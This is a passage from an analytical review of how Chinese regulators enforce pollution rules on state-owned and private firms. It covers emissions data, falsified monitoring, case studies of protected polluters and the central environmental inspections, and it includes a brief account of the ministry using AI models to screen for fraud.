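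Ordinary penalty records have a similar gap, because an unrecorded violation leads to no fine. Suppose a state plant and a private plant each break the limit on 100 days. The bureau records 20 of the state plant's violations and 80 of the private plant's, and it fines both plants for every violation it records. The private plant is therefore four times as likely to be fined for a violation, but a researcher who divides fines by recorded violations gets 100% for each plant and concludes that the bureau treats them equally.

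The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Large plants are more likely to have continuous monitoring, so a bureau may catch violations at a state power station that it would miss at a private workshop. Controlling for recorded violations would then make the bureau look more lenient towards the state plant than it was.

False data make the problem worse. Jingjing Wang describes how the ministry named 19 large companies in 2013 that had repeatedly faked their desulphurisation figures. They included China's five main power companies, the coal producer Shenhua and the oil company PetroChina. A firm whose false figures go undetected can have a short penalty record even if no official has decided to protect it.

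Penalty records also leave out the refunds and subsidies that firms receive. Wang and Wheeler knew how much plants had paid in levies but not how much they later received in refunds for pollution control. Jingjing Wang notes that large firms with state ownership can receive tens of millions of yuan a year in subsidies despite manipulating their data. Two firms with the same fines may therefore have very different net costs.

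Liu and colleagues' study of executive liability does not compare state firms with private ones, and no study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have compared their penalties while holding violations constant. That comparison would require evidence of violations that does not depend on the bureau's own decisions, such as smokestack sensor readings matched plant by plant with the fines that followed.

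## Emissions data by ownership, and how far the data can be trusted

Penalty records cover only the violations a bureau chose to punish. Emissions figures can show whether state firms pollute more even where those records are incomplete, but most of the figures come from the polluters, who have reasons to understate them.

Many studies compare firms by emission intensity, the amount of a pollutant a firm emits per unit of sales. Without this adjustment, a large steelworks would look worse than a small one just because it makes more steel.

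### Emissions per yuan of sales

Jiang, Lin and Lin (2014), in *The Determinants of Pollution Levels*, compared six types of firm using 2,842 yearly records from 1,882 firms in 116 cities, covering 2006 and 2007. State firms not listed on a stock exchange account for 14% of the records. The comparison controls for each firm's industry, size, age, exports and profits, and for conditions in its city.

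For the same sales, foreign firms emitted 38% less sulphur dioxide, 63% less wastewater and 35% less soot than state firms. Domestic listed companies and limited companies outside state ownership also did better than state firms on sulphur dioxide and wastewater. However, firms registered as private, a quarter of the sample, did not differ significantly from state firms on any of the three pollutants. The results for listed companies are weak evidence about private firms, because the state can be a listed company's main shareholder. The study therefore provides stronger evidence of a gap between state and foreign firms than of one between state and Chinese private firms.

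Foreign firms' advantage was clearest in paper, chemicals, non-metal minerals such as cement, and electricity and heat. These four industries produced over 85% of the sample's emissions but only 28% of its sales. In other industries, foreign firms did clearly better only on wastewater.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether firms pollute more where local protectionism is stronger. They measured protectionism by a province's barriers to outside companies, using an index on which Guangdong scored 0.76 and Qinghai 9.51. Each extra point was associated with about 14% more wastewater and 12% more soot per unit of sales, but no significant change in sulphur dioxide. Officials who keep out outside companies may also excuse local polluters, but the index does not measure that directly. The link was stronger for small firms than for large ones, which would be surprising if officials were mainly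 protecting a few giant state firms.

Le, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a much larger sample in *Ownership structure and air pollution*, with 1,823 state firms and 13,406 others, apparently all from 2013. They counted a firm as state-owned if the state held more than 30% of it. On average, state firms emitted more than five times as much nitrogen oxide per yuan of revenue as the others, and seven times as much dust.

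Much of the gap reflects the industries that state firms are in. State firms made up more than half of the firms in coal mining, oil and gas extraction, and power and heat. Le and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with controls for industry, region, size, profit, debt, age and spending on waste-gas treatment, then also controlled for the amount of fuel each firm burned per yuan of revenue. The table, calculated from their estimates, shows how much of the original gap remained.

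| Pollutant | Average gap between state and other firms | Gap left after controls | Gap left after also allowing for fuel use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste gas | 100% | 29% | 23% |
| Nitrogen oxides | 100% | 30% | 20% |
| Dust | 100% | 50% | 40% |

State firms still emitted significantly more of all three, partly because they burned more fuel for each yuan they earned. Le and colleagues attribute this to soft budget constraints. State plants could be this wasteful even if the local bureau treated every plant alike.

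Individual industries also differ considerably from the average. When Le and colleagues simply compared waste gas within each industry, state firms had higher emission intensity in 11 industries and lower intensity in 16.

Their most direct test for leniency was to divide the cities by economic growth. In cities growing more slowly than their province, where officials might be keener to protect output, state firms emitted significantly more waste gas per yuan than other firms. In the remaining cities, the gap was about half as large and not statistically significant. Le and colleagues suggest that struggling cities relax the rules for state firms, but the difference between the two gaps is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

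### Large firms and collective firms

Some studies are more favorable to state firms. In the survey in *Who Pollutes?*, the largest state firms matched private and foreign ones on environmental protection. The survey is sometimes cited as evidence that big state firms lead in this area, but it doesn't show that.

*Government Engagement, Environmental Policy, and Environmental Performance* (Chang, Li and Lu, 2015) covers listed companies in the eight most polluting industries over ten years. Among the state-owned companies, those with greater government ownership had higher capital spending on environmental protection. This does not show that they emitted less, since a company can buy a scrubber and leave it off.

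Private ownership is not reliably cleaner either. In *Industrial Ownership and Environmental Performance*, Wang and Jin (2007) found that collectively owned firms did better on water pollution than both state and private firms. They suggest that communities take more account of a factory's harm when they own it. In Zhenjiang, collectively owned plants had received the largest discounts on the pollution levy. The two samples are different, but together they suggest that firms with favourable treatment are not necessarily the worst polluters.

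### More sulphur dioxide and more scrubbing

Zhang (2021), in *Industrial Ownership and Environmental Performance Revisited*, argues that earlier research confused how much a firm pollutes with how much effort it makes to clean up. Zhang separates the two using the removal rate, the share of its sulphur dioxide that a plant captures before release.

Suppose one plant produces 100 tons of sulphur dioxide and captures 60%, while another produces 40 tons and captures 50%. The first plant emits 40 tons and the second only 20, although the first has the higher removal rate. (These figures are invented.)

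Zhang used data on 159 cities from 2003 to 2009. For each city, Zhang calculated the share of revenue in the power, steel and cement industries that went to state-controlled firms, then followed changes within the city over time. This removes the effect of fixed differences between cities, such as a local coalfield.

Both emissions and removal rose with state ownership. When state firms' revenue was 1% higher, a city's industrial sulphur dioxide emissions were about 0.04% higher. (Zhang's text gives 4%, but the estimates imply 0.04%.) When the state share of revenue rose by ten percentage points, the removal rate rose by about half a percentage point. This is a small improvement relative to the average rate of 31%, and it is only weakly significant with all the controls included. Larger plants also had higher removal rates, but the link with state ownership remained after controlling for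 plant size and profitability.

In a comparison between cities, however, those with a larger state share had lower removal rates on average, so they seem to have started behind and partly caught up.

Zhang's explanation, which is close to the obedience theory, is that the central government gave the big state firms much of the work of meeting the 2006 targets, so their managers treated scrubbing as a political mission. Zhang also found that cities with more state ownership responded less to a subsidy for running scrubbers, and took this as a sign that state managers were not thinking mainly of profit. But a soft budget constraint would have the same effect, because managers who expect the state to cover their costs need a subsidy less. The estimate is also shaky, because Zhang identifies the subsidy only by date and so cannot separate its effect from those of other national changes at the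 time.

Maurel and Pernet's study of the 2006 targets seems at first to contradict this account. In cities that state firms did not dominate, sulphur dioxide fell by about 4.9% in response to the average target, while cities with a strong state presence made no comparable cut. Wealth does not explain the difference, because average income per person was almost identical in the two groups, at about 28,500 yuan.

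Both results can be true. A city with many state power stations could capture a rising share of its sulphur dioxide while burning so much more coal that its total emissions did not fall. Both studies use data on cities rather than individual plants, so they cannot show which plants were responsible. Private firms in state-dominated cities might have been the ones that failed to respond.

### From emissions to enforcement

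Higher emissions do not prove that enforcement is lenient, partly because the main limits for power plants apply to the concentration of a pollutant in the waste gas, not to emissions per yuan of revenue. From July 2014, for example, most existing coal power plants could emit no more than 200 milligrams of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre of waste gas. An inefficient plant might burn twice as much coal as a modern one for the same revenue, and so have a high emission intensity, but still meet the limit.

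The age and size of a plant's equipment matter too. In *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018) found that plants that missed the 2014 limits tended to have smaller, older boilers, which could be technically difficult or expensive to bring into compliance. In the regions with the strictest limits, small plants under county governments had the lowest compliance rates, and most of these supplied heat as well as power. County officials may have been protecting them, or the plants may have been hard to upgrade.

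A fair comparison therefore needs plants in the same industry with boilers of similar type, size and age. Jiang and colleagues and Le and colleagues both use company age, which is a weak substitute for boiler age because an old company may run a new boiler.

Some statistical controls can hide leniency. If a bureau lets state plants operate without scrubbers, a study that compares only plants with similar treatment equipment would remove the difference that leniency caused. Le and colleagues control for spending on waste-gas treatment, so they may understate the gap between state and private firms.

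Emissions above the legal limit are a better measure of compliance than total emissions, because only the excess is a violation. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 8% of the firms that reported sulphur dioxide emissions admitted exceeding the limit. The figure was 11% for soot and 19% for wastewater. Private firms did not consistently do better than state firms on this measure either. Excess pollution was lower in cities where companies were more confident that their legal rights would be protected, but total pollution was not.

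Le and colleagues compare firms more directly for 2016, using a national platform where firms publish their own monitoring results. State firms exceeded air pollution limits on an average of 32.6 days and private firms on 32.7. Foreign firms did so on 37.7 days, although they emitted less per yuan than state firms in Jiang and colleagues' study. These averages do not account for industry or for how far each firm exceeded its limit. Still, they suggest that state firms can emit far more relative to their revenue without breaking the limits more often.

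### The polluters' own figures

The plants in Jiang and colleagues' study reported their emissions on a yearly form. The ministry made surprise inspections and could punish false reports, but the reported figures also determined each plant's pollution charges, so plants saved money by reporting lower emissions.

For sulphur dioxide, the plants did not even report a measurement. A power station calculated its emissions from the coal it had burned:

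Sulphur dioxide = coal burned × sulphur content × 0.8 × 2 × (1 − removal rate)

The 0.8 is the share of the sulphur that turns into gas, and the 2 reflects the fact that sulphur dioxide weighs twice as much as the sulphur in it. Suppose a station burns 100,000 tons of coal containing 1% sulphur and reports a removal rate of 90%. Its official emissions are:

100,000 × 0.01 × 0.8 × 2 × 0.1 = 160 tons

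If the plant ran its scrubber only half the time, its true removal rate would be 45% and it would emit 880 tons. It could hide more than four-fifths of those emissions while reporting its coal use accurately.

This weakens Zhang's evidence that state ownership improves scrubbing, because the city removal rates are based mainly on data from plants' own treatment and monitoring equipment. Some of the higher removal Zhang found could be false reporting of the kind the ministry exposed at the main power companies in 2013, although those cases do not show how common such reporting was between 2003 and 2009.

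### Checking smokestack monitors from space

Continuous monitoring should be harder to falsify than a yearly form. Karplus and colleagues checked smokestack readings against satellite measurements. They studied the period around 1 July 2014, when the sulphur dioxide limit for existing coal plants fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 200 in most places. In "key regions", mainly around Beijing and in the Yangtze and Pearl River deltas, it fell to 50.

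Monitors at 256 power plants in Guangdong, Hubei, Shandong and Shanghai took hourly readings from November 2013 to July 2016. The average sulphur dioxide concentration they recorded fell by 13.9% after the deadline.

Plant managers cannot tamper with satellite readings, but a satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide over an area and cannot isolate one smokestack. Karplus and colleagues therefore chose 35 plants that each accounted for at least half of the coal power capacity within 35 kilometres. The monitors at these plants recorded a 36.8% fall in sulphur dioxide, while the satellite recorded a fall of 18.3%.

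This difference can arise without cheating. If a plant halves its emissions and the factories around it change nothing, total emissions in the area fall by less than half. When Karplus and colleagues kept only the plants with at least 70% of local capacity, the monitors and the satellite showed almost the same fall in the regions with the looser limit, about 27%.

In the key regions, by contrast, monitors showed a fall of about 40% (51% on the study's logarithmic scale), while the satellite showed no change. Other factories nearby had not increased their emissions enough to cancel out a real improvement at the power plants.

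Karplus and colleagues also found suspicious gaps in the data. Plants sometimes stopped reporting readings for a few weeks, explaining that their pollution controls had not worked properly. When reporting resumed, the readings were much better in the key regions but had changed little elsewhere. Plants also had an incentive to cheat, since the penalty for falsifying data had historically been lower than the penalty for exceeding the limit.

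Plants may also have moved production to boilers without monitors. Every reading would then be accurate, but the plant as a whole would be no cleaner. The evidence from the key regions is also limited to 190 monthly observations, probably from fewer than ten plants.

In the key regions, the share of hourly readings within the limit dropped from nearly 100% to about half after the deadline. Plants would hardly have reported so many violations if they had all been faking their data freely. Karplus and colleagues conclude that manipulation was far from universal but may have grown as compliance became more expensive.

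They compared regions rather than owners, so their results do not show whether state plants falsify more than private ones. If state managers have more to lose from a recorded violation, the system could make state plants look cleaner than they are. If private owners are more afraid of fines, the bias would favor private plants.

National totals seem more reliable than figures for individual plants. *Satellite NO2 retrievals suggest China has exceeded its NOx reduction goals* (de Foy, Lu and Streets, 2016) examined satellite readings for 18 pollution hotspots over 11 years. In most areas, nitrogen dioxide rose until about 2011 and then fell sharply until 2015. This agreed well with the official national figures, which were available up to 2014. Those figures come from an emission inventory. Researchers compile such inventories by combining levels of activity, such as coal use, with an estimate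 of how much pollution each unit of activity causes (*India Is Overtaking China as the World's Largest Emitter*). An inventory can get the national trend right even if many plants' own reports are wrong.

### What officials report and where they look

City officials also have reasons to falsify readings if their superiors judge them on air quality. Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu (2022) studied Chinese cities' switch to automatic air monitors in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* Reported levels of PM10, a measure of fine and coarse particles in the air, rose by 35% immediately after a city's monitors became automatic and stayed higher. The air could hardly have become that much dirtier overnight, so the earlier readings must have been too low. These monitors measure a city's air rather than any plant's emissions, but the finding suggests that older city readings are an unreliable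 check on what plants reported.

Even when monitors are accurate, officials may concentrate enforcement where it will improve the readings. A monitor in a river detects pollution from plants upstream but not from those downstream. He, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China*, compared plants just upstream of monitors with plants just downstream. The upstream plants emitted at least 57% less organic pollution, measured as chemical oxygen demand. They were also about 24% less productive, apparently because of the cost of stricter regulation. This productivity gap appeared only after the government linked officials' promotion to the readings.

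A state plant may therefore seem to be treated leniently when it is simply downstream of a monitor. A fair comparison of state and private plants would have to account for their positions on the river.

### The 2026 campaign and the use of AI

False data remain a problem. Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said fraud by monitoring agencies was still serious and called for zero tolerance. The ministry and other departments are running a three-stage campaign to identify problems across the sector, correct them, and then set standards for how agencies operate.

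The agencies must begin by inspecting themselves and listing the problems they find. This again relies on self-reporting, and an agency that has sold false results has little reason to list them. The authorities plan spot checks for concealed problems and for corrections that exist only on paper. The Code also bans specific kinds of fraud, such as swapping samples, altering measurement conditions, and inventing records.

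If a polluter chooses and pays the agency that tests its emissions, the agency may lose business by reporting a violation. So an outside tester may be no more independent than the plant's own staff. Xinhua does not say how many agencies have cheated or whether their customers included state firms.

The ministry also uses AI to look for fraud. *Advanced tech enabling eco enforcement* (2026), a China Daily report from November, describes a system that connects more than 17,000 vehicle inspection agencies with remote monitoring data from over 6.3 million heavy-duty vehicles. AI models search the data for 20 types of suspected violation, such as the use of cheating devices. In 2026, the ministry sent leads from the models to more than 2,300 agencies for checking, and about 70% of the leads proved accurate. Officials opened cases against more than 1,400 agencies, over 50 of which lost their qualifications.

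The 70% figure shows how often the models were right when they flagged fraud, but not how much fraud they missed. The ministry also says that the proportion of inspection agencies that are fraudulent has fallen by 48 percentage points since 2024, which would mean that at least 48% of the agencies it counted in 2024 were fraudulent.

For water pollution, the ministry uses satellite images of more than 620,000 river junctions and discharge points, together with an AI model, to look for suspicious discharges. Other models search social media daily for complaints. By late November, the ministry had sent local authorities nearly 2,800 leads from this screening, and more than 2,100 pollution problems had been dealt with. The system gives the ministry information independent of bureau reports, but local authorities still handle the leads. The published figures do not show how many leads concerned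 state firms, or whether local authorities were slower to act on those.

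## Interviews, violation databases and cases of protected polluters

Penalty records and emissions data rarely show why local authorities act on a violation or hold back. Researchers have learned these reasons mainly from interviews and disputes that became public.

### A database of violations by central state firms

Eaton and Kostka collected 2,370 reports of central state firms or their subsidiaries breaking environmental rules between 2004 and 2016. Air pollution accounts for 60% of the reports and water pollution for 26%. Another 10% are for procedural violations, such as starting a project without an environmental assessment. The most serious cases are industrial accidents that killed people.

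Six companies account for 62% of the reports. Among power generators, Eaton and Kostka list 301 for Guodian, 274 for Huadian, 262 for Huaneng and 232 for Datang. Among oil companies, they list 211 for Sinopec and 181 for CNPC, the parent of PetroChina. In Shandong, the province with the most reports, 176 of the 255 concern power generation. Large coal plants there had failed to use the required scrubbers.

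Central firms broke the rules often and in nearly every province, whereas earlier research had mostly blamed small private factories and former township enterprises for routine violations. Eaton and Kostka point out that the database does not show that central firms broke the rules more than other firms, because it contains no local state, private or foreign firms. The six companies also run many plants, so their high counts may partly reflect their size.

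About 95% of the reports came from a website run by the Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs, a Chinese non-governmental organisation that gathers local bureaus' monthly lists of violations. Eaton and Kostka found the rest in a ministry list of major cases, a crowd-sourced map and the press. They assume that the true number is higher because powerful firms kept some violations out of the records. Still, local bureaus recorded violations by central firms more than two thousand times, so protection cannot have been complete.

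The source of the data also makes the provinces hard to compare. Hainan has only seven reports, perhaps because it has few central firms, its plants are clean or its bureaus record little. Across provinces, the number of reports rises with the revenue of state-owned industry (a correlation of 0.69), as one would expect if more plants produce more violations. But the number of reports correlates almost as strongly with spending on treating industrial pollution (0.65), so some provinces may have many reports because they take pollution seriously.

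Eaton and Kostka also draw on more than 190 interviews with officials, managers and members of civil society groups, held between 2010 and 2012 in Beijing and five other provinces and regions. The interviews covered environmental policy in general, and trouble with central state firms came up in several places. They took place before the 2015 law and the central inspections, when officials had weaker penalties to threaten and less to fear from Beijing.

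### Local protectionism

In local protectionism, local officials shield polluters that they depend on for growth, jobs or revenue. Eaton and Kostka think these officials value firms owned by the central government more as employers and suppliers of essential services than as sources of revenue.

Company managers may also hold local office. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Shaanxi County Government Permeated by Local Oil Interests* (2005) summarises a Chinese newspaper's investigation of Jingbian county in Shaanxi province. The general manager of the county's largest state firm, an oil driller, was also the deputy county head. About 50 other officials held jobs at the firm and drew a second income, apparently in breach of a national directive issued the year before. County environmental bureaus were then departments of the county government, so an inspector who fined the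 driller would have been penalising a company run by a superior.

Local governments can go beyond ignoring violations and deceive Beijing to protect a whole industry. According to Reuters' *China blasts 2 provinces for deception in environment fight* (2017), the ministry accused Binzhou, a centre of aluminium smelting in Shandong, of using fake certificates to evade capacity cuts.

### Central protectionism

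Central protectionism works mainly through SASAC's evaluations of company heads, which favour profit and scale because SASAC's mandate is to maintain and increase the value of state assets. Managers who want promotion therefore have a reason to save money on pollution control, without SASAC having to ask anyone to drop a pollution case.

A personnel manager at one of the big state oil companies told Eaton and Kostka that environmental performance still counted for little in promotions in 2011, even after SASAC had added energy saving and emission cuts to its criteria. The manager described an executive from Tianjin who was promoted for controlling costs. The executive had also cut energy use, but the company treated this as a by-product of saving money. In another case, 200 tons of a pollutant leaked in Shaanxi, and the person in charge received 18 months' probation.

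This testimony from inside a company is useful, but there is little of it. Eaton and Kostka cite the same Beijing interview for the manager's account of promotions and for their claim that the high rank of company heads hinders enforcement. The total of 190 interviews therefore overstates how many people gave evidence on central protectionism.

*Under the Dome*, a 2015 documentary by the journalist Chai Jing, offers some support for this. An environment ministry official tells Chai about being afraid to speak in case people notice that the ministry has no teeth. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, says of the oil companies, "You can't control them." The planning agency is one of the most powerful bodies in Beijing, so giving the environment ministry a higher rank or a larger budget might not have solved the problem.

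Since 2011, SASAC has required central firms to publish yearly reports on social responsibility, including environmental protection. These reports put little pressure on managers if nobody checks them. In 2014, independent auditors had certified only about 5% of the social responsibility reports from companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen.

### The Shanxi power companies

Local and central protectionism often overlap, as they did in a district in Shanxi province that had to meet strict national targets for energy efficiency. Firms owned by the province or the central government used 60% of the energy consumed by the district's larger enterprises, so officials concentrated on the two biggest users. Both were power generators belonging to the North China Grid Company, a subsidiary of the central firm State Grid.

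The district could not give orders to the generators, so it asked the city government to "coordinate" with them, then the province, and finally State Grid's headquarters in Beijing. None of these appeals worked. Officials also worried that if they pressed too hard, the companies would cut the district's electricity.

The district wanted the firms to comply, at least at first. But their owner in Beijing did not make them comply, and fear of power cuts then gave local officials a reason to stop trying. The dispute was about energy saving rather than illegal emissions, and the account comes from a district economic official who had to answer for a target. Even so, a district environmental bureau would have faced the same owner and the same threat of power cuts, with less influence.

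### Anqing's fine on Sinopec

Local officials have sometimes punished central firms. The best-known case is a Sinopec refinery in Anqing, a city in Anhui province. The refinery's general manager sat on the standing committee of the city's Party committee, the small group of leaders who run the city. *Major precedent set against polluters* (Wang, 2013) reports that residents had complained about the smell but the authorities had not responded. In June 2013, the bureau fined the refinery 90,000 yuan after an accident released polluting emissions. It was the refinery's first such fine in almost 40 years of operation, according to an editorial quoted in China Daily's *SOEs should be regulated for environment protection* (2013).

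Eaton and Kostka trace the fine to unusual circumstances. Residents had posted photographs of the pollution online. The bureau also had a new director, a former vice-mayor who was far more powerful than most bureau heads and often visited the provincial bureau and the ministry to win their support. The city then put a vice-mayor in charge of the matter. The vice-mayor contacted the ministry, and Sinopec paid. Eaton and Kostka believe that Sinopec would have escaped punishment under an ordinary director.

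They say that local bureaus typically had no authority to charge central firms. Ma Jun, who runs the Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs, told Wang that the bureaus had authority over the firms' local branches in theory but always gave in to orders from above. Ma's version fits better with the levy records, which show bureaus collecting payments from plants under national supervision in 1993.

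The 90,000 yuan fine equalled a little over one second of Sinopec's revenue in the previous year, which was about 2.5 trillion yuan. But a low fine can reflect a legal cap rather than favouritism. In 2005, an explosion at a PetroChina subsidiary in Jilin province sent about 100 tonnes of waste containing benzene into the Songhua River, and cities downstream cut off water to 3.8 million people for several days. The national environmental agency fined the company one million yuan, which China Dialogue's *Maximum fine for Songhua River polluter* describes as the most the law allowed for any company.

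### Lanzhou and the Changqing oil field

PetroChina was the biggest employer and taxpayer in Lanzhou, the capital of Gansu province. In 2014, a benzene leak contaminated the city's water supply, and fires at the company's refinery plants polluted the air. Eaton and Kostka count four serious incidents, none of which led to a fine or to criminal or civil charges. PetroChina called such leaks normal and unavoidable for such a large enterprise.

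After another incident in January 2015, the city's environmental bureau publicly criticised PetroChina and demanded that it apologise to residents. The mayor later said the bureau had given no warning. The bureau's director had personal reasons to be bold, since the two previous directors had lost their jobs for failing to control pollution. The bureau may also have hoped to force the company to move a refinery out of the city. The move would have cost about 60 billion yuan, which neither the company nor the city government was willing to pay.

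Shaming PetroChina did not require its cooperation, whereas collecting money from it did. PetroChina's Changqing oil field had damaged water and soil around Yulin, a city in Shaanxi, between 2009 and 2012. The company refused to pay for this, and the province's vice-governor tried to settle the dispute without success. In October 2013, a district court in Yulin froze 22 of the oil field's bank accounts. China Daily (2013) puts the unpaid total at 850 million yuan, including an overdue fine of 110 million. (Eaton and Kostka treat the 110 million as a separate charge.)

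The freeze brought the company back to negotiations, and by early December the court had released 21 of the accounts. The court succeeded where a vice-governor had failed because it could freeze the company's money without going through the company's superiors in Beijing. The oil field's environmental problems continued. In March 2015, one of its production plants had two crude oil spills, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China* (2015).

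### Anshan Steel and the Qingdao explosion

Anshan Iron and Steel, a central state firm in Liaoning province, refused to replace coke ovens and dust-removal equipment that did not meet the required standard. The provincial environmental bureau ordered it to stop production, but the company ignored the order and ended up on a national blacklist in 2014. A ministry official called the case "the result of polluting with impunity."

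Officials can treat a small private factory very differently. Caixin's *China's Sweeping Pollution Crackdown Puts Chill on Economy* (2017) describes a man named Liu, whose factory in Jiyang county, Shandong, employed about a dozen people. Officials sealed the factory at least twice in a few months, and while it was sealed he could not carry on as Anshan did. Liu was accused of using land without permits, but said the business had been legal for the previous two years.

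In November 2013, a leaking Sinopec pipeline caught fire in the port city of Qingdao, and the explosion killed 62 people. Ten days later, Sinopec received a national award for corporate social responsibility. The award suggests that a central firm's public reputation was a poor guide to its conduct. The explosion alone does not show that regulators were lenient, since serious accidents can also happen at strictly supervised firms.

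### Penalties that reached central firms

Officials outside the environmental bureaus sometimes had more influence over central firms, because they controlled something the firms wanted. In 2014, a local planning agency in Inner Mongolia found that a Huaneng company was collecting subsidies for scrubbers that it was not running properly. The agency cut the subsidies and fined the company 17 million yuan, almost 190 times the fine in Anqing. The ministry had similar influence because it approved new projects. In August 2013, it announced that it would stop approving projects by PetroChina and Sinopec because they had missed environmental targets.

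Eaton and Kostka argue that local action against central firms made the news because it was rare, but by 2016 it was no longer rare in some places. In June 2016, the environmental bureau in Guangzhou, the capital of Guangdong province, fined Sinopec's local branch 550,000 yuan because its permit left out 12 exhaust outlets, as recorded in Guangzhou Environmental Protection Bureau's *穗环法罚〔2016〕19号* (2016). Six weeks later, it fined the branch another 120,000 yuan for building a plastics unit without environmental approval. Guangzhou Environmental Protection Bureau's *穗环法罚〔2016〕31号* (2016) records the company's defence that it had prepared the environmental assessment but the provincial department had refused to accept it.

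The bureau was strict even about a small breach. Guangzhou Environmental Protection Bureau's *穗环法罚〔2017〕55号* (2017) concerns an odour reading of 22 at the refinery's boundary, where the limit was 20. Sinopec blamed passing traffic and nearby warehouses that smelled of fish and animal feed, and asked to be excused. The bureau looked into the warehouses and penalised the company anyway.

These decisions come from a single rich city, which probably depends much less on one refinery than Anqing does. They also date from after the 2015 law, so bureaus may have become bolder since Eaton and Kostka's interviews. State firms elsewhere kept breaking the rules. On a surprise visit to Henan province in February 2023, the environment minister singled out several energy and steel companies, all state-owned, according to South China Morning Post's *China's environment chief names and shames state-owned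 pollution cheats in snap inspection* (2023).

### Private firms with friends in government

Large private firms can win protection too. Fieldwork in 2018 and 2019 followed 24 private firms in the coastal cities of Guangzhou, Wenzhou and Nantong, and included interviews with 57 owners, managers, business association leaders, environmental activists and officials.

One of the firms was a Guangzhou pump manufacturer that had more than 600 employees and paid 20 million yuan a year in tax. Its owner was a delegate to the local people's congress. In 2018, the district environmental bureau found too much ammonia in the wastewater from an industrial zone and penalised 80% of the companies there, with fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The pump manufacturer was more worried about its reputation than the money, because a published penalty could hurt its bids for public contracts.

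The owner first argued with the bureau and then asked the district government for a formal review, but neither changed the decision. After a phone call, the district head mediated and the bureau dropped the penalty. In return, the companies agreed to truck their wastewater to a treatment plant until a pipe was ready. They had a reasonable defence, since the district had not finished the pipe it had promised, but smaller firms with equally good arguments may not know the district head.

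In Wenzhou, the city government ordered synthetic leather makers to remove at least half of their production lines by the end of 2015. Small firms asked their business association for help, and it tried to organise a petition. The larger members refused to sign because they thought the small firms were competing unfairly by saving on pollution control. By the deadline, 77% of the synthetic leather firms in the district studied had closed, nearly all of them small. The larger ones survived by upgrading their equipment or giving up one or two lines. This is weaker evidence of protection than the Guangzhou case, because a firm that can afford to upgrade may survive even if officials treat all firms alike.

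Small firms did better in Nantong, where large firms shared their problem. Officials required 38 steel cable factories to send their wastewater to a treatment plant that did not serve their district, so the factories had to transport it by road. About ten larger firms offered to pay most of the cost of a new plant nearby, and their owners used their contacts to reach the district's leaders. The district agreed and set up a state firm as the plant's largest shareholder. The lobbying gave the factories a cheaper way to comply rather than permission to pollute.

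The most extreme case of protection for a private company involves the chilli sauce maker Laoganma, a major taxpayer in Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province. Residents had long complained about greasy fumes from its plants. Shen and colleagues report that a local government, to attract one of these plants, took responsibility for the company's pollution control and paid for it with public money. It also signed a contract restricting the local environmental bureau's enforcement.

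This arrangement broke down after a central inspection team arrived in April 2017 and received 19 complaints about the fumes in three days. The team summoned the company four times that year, and the city and provincial authorities then made their own demands. Laoganma eventually changed its technology and moved its factory.

### Ownership or economic weight

Laoganma, a private company, received as much protection as any state firm described here, so state ownership is not necessary for protection. It is harder to tell whether state ownership adds protection beyond what economic importance provides, because the best-known state firms are also very large. The table sorts some of the cases by ownership and economic importance.

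| | Important to the local economy | Small |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned | Sinopec in Anqing: no fine for almost 40 years. PetroChina in Lanzhou: no fine or charges after four serious incidents | No case |
| Private | Laoganma: a contract limiting enforcement. Guangzhou pump manufacturer: penalty dropped | Wenzhou leather firms: most closed. Liu's factory in Jiyang: sealed at least twice |

The private cases suggest that a firm's economic importance matters, since large firms did better than small ones. Neither main study can show whether ownership also matters, because Eaton and Kostka covered only central state firms and the fieldwork on lobbying covered only private ones. Both studies also rely on disputes that someone was willing to discuss. If a bureau never challenges a refinery, there may be no dispute to study, as was the case in Anqing for most of its refinery's history.

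Shen and colleagues examined economic weight more broadly by matching smokestack readings with the output of several thousand firms. They compared firms of the same ownership type and industry in the same province and year. Between 2014 and 2016, a firm whose share of its city's industrial output was one percentage point higher committed about 7% more violations. (Their text gives 0.07%, but their estimates imply about 7%.) The link was clearest in cities where a few firms dominated the economy. Because the study compares firms of the same ownership type, state ownership cannot explain the result, but the study also does not show whether state firms received additional protection.

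The cases suggest that central ownership changes the kind of protection a firm has. The pump manufacturer's owner considered raising the issue in the people's congress but feared seeming disloyal, and asked the district head for a favour instead. Laoganma also depended on the goodwill of local officials, who withdrew their protection once Beijing pressured them. In Shanxi and Yulin, by contrast, local officials wanted the centrally owned firms to comply but could not make them. More pressure on local governments might therefore end the protection of a firm like Laoganma but do little about a centrally owned firm that those governments cannot control.

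## The rules and official results of the central inspections

Central inspections usually work indirectly, as they did with Laoganma. The teams visit factories but mainly target the officials responsible for them, and they leave most punishment to local authorities.

### From an unpublished plan to a statute

Before 2015, national inspectors tried supervising particular industries, policies and regions. The inspection office's explanation, reported in China Youth Daily (Liu and Zhang, 2021), is that this failed because it remained unclear who would act on the results and how, even though local leaders took the checks seriously.

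On 1 July 2015, a top Party body, now called the Central Commission for Comprehensively Deepening Reforms, adopted a trial plan for inspecting local leaders. The plan made Party committees and governments equally responsible for the environment. A province's Party secretary outranks its governor, so a rule that binds only the government does not cover the most powerful official. Companion rules from August 2015 made leaders liable for environmental damage even after they had left office. The government did not officially release the inspection plan, according to *new central environmental inspection rules*.

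The first team went to Hebei, the industrial province that surrounds Beijing, in December 2015. In findings published in May 2016, it criticized the province's former Party leader for "not really" taking environmental protection seriously between 2013 and July 2015. Liu and Zhang report that such blunt language attracted wide attention, though the leader had already left the post.

Four more batches followed in 2016 and 2017. According to Shen and colleagues, teams had visited all 31 provincial-level regions of mainland China by September 2017. Local officials could not yet know whether the teams would come back. The central government announced regular repeats only in December 2017, after the first round, according to Karplus and Wu. In 2018 it sent teams back to check whether provinces had corrected the problems.

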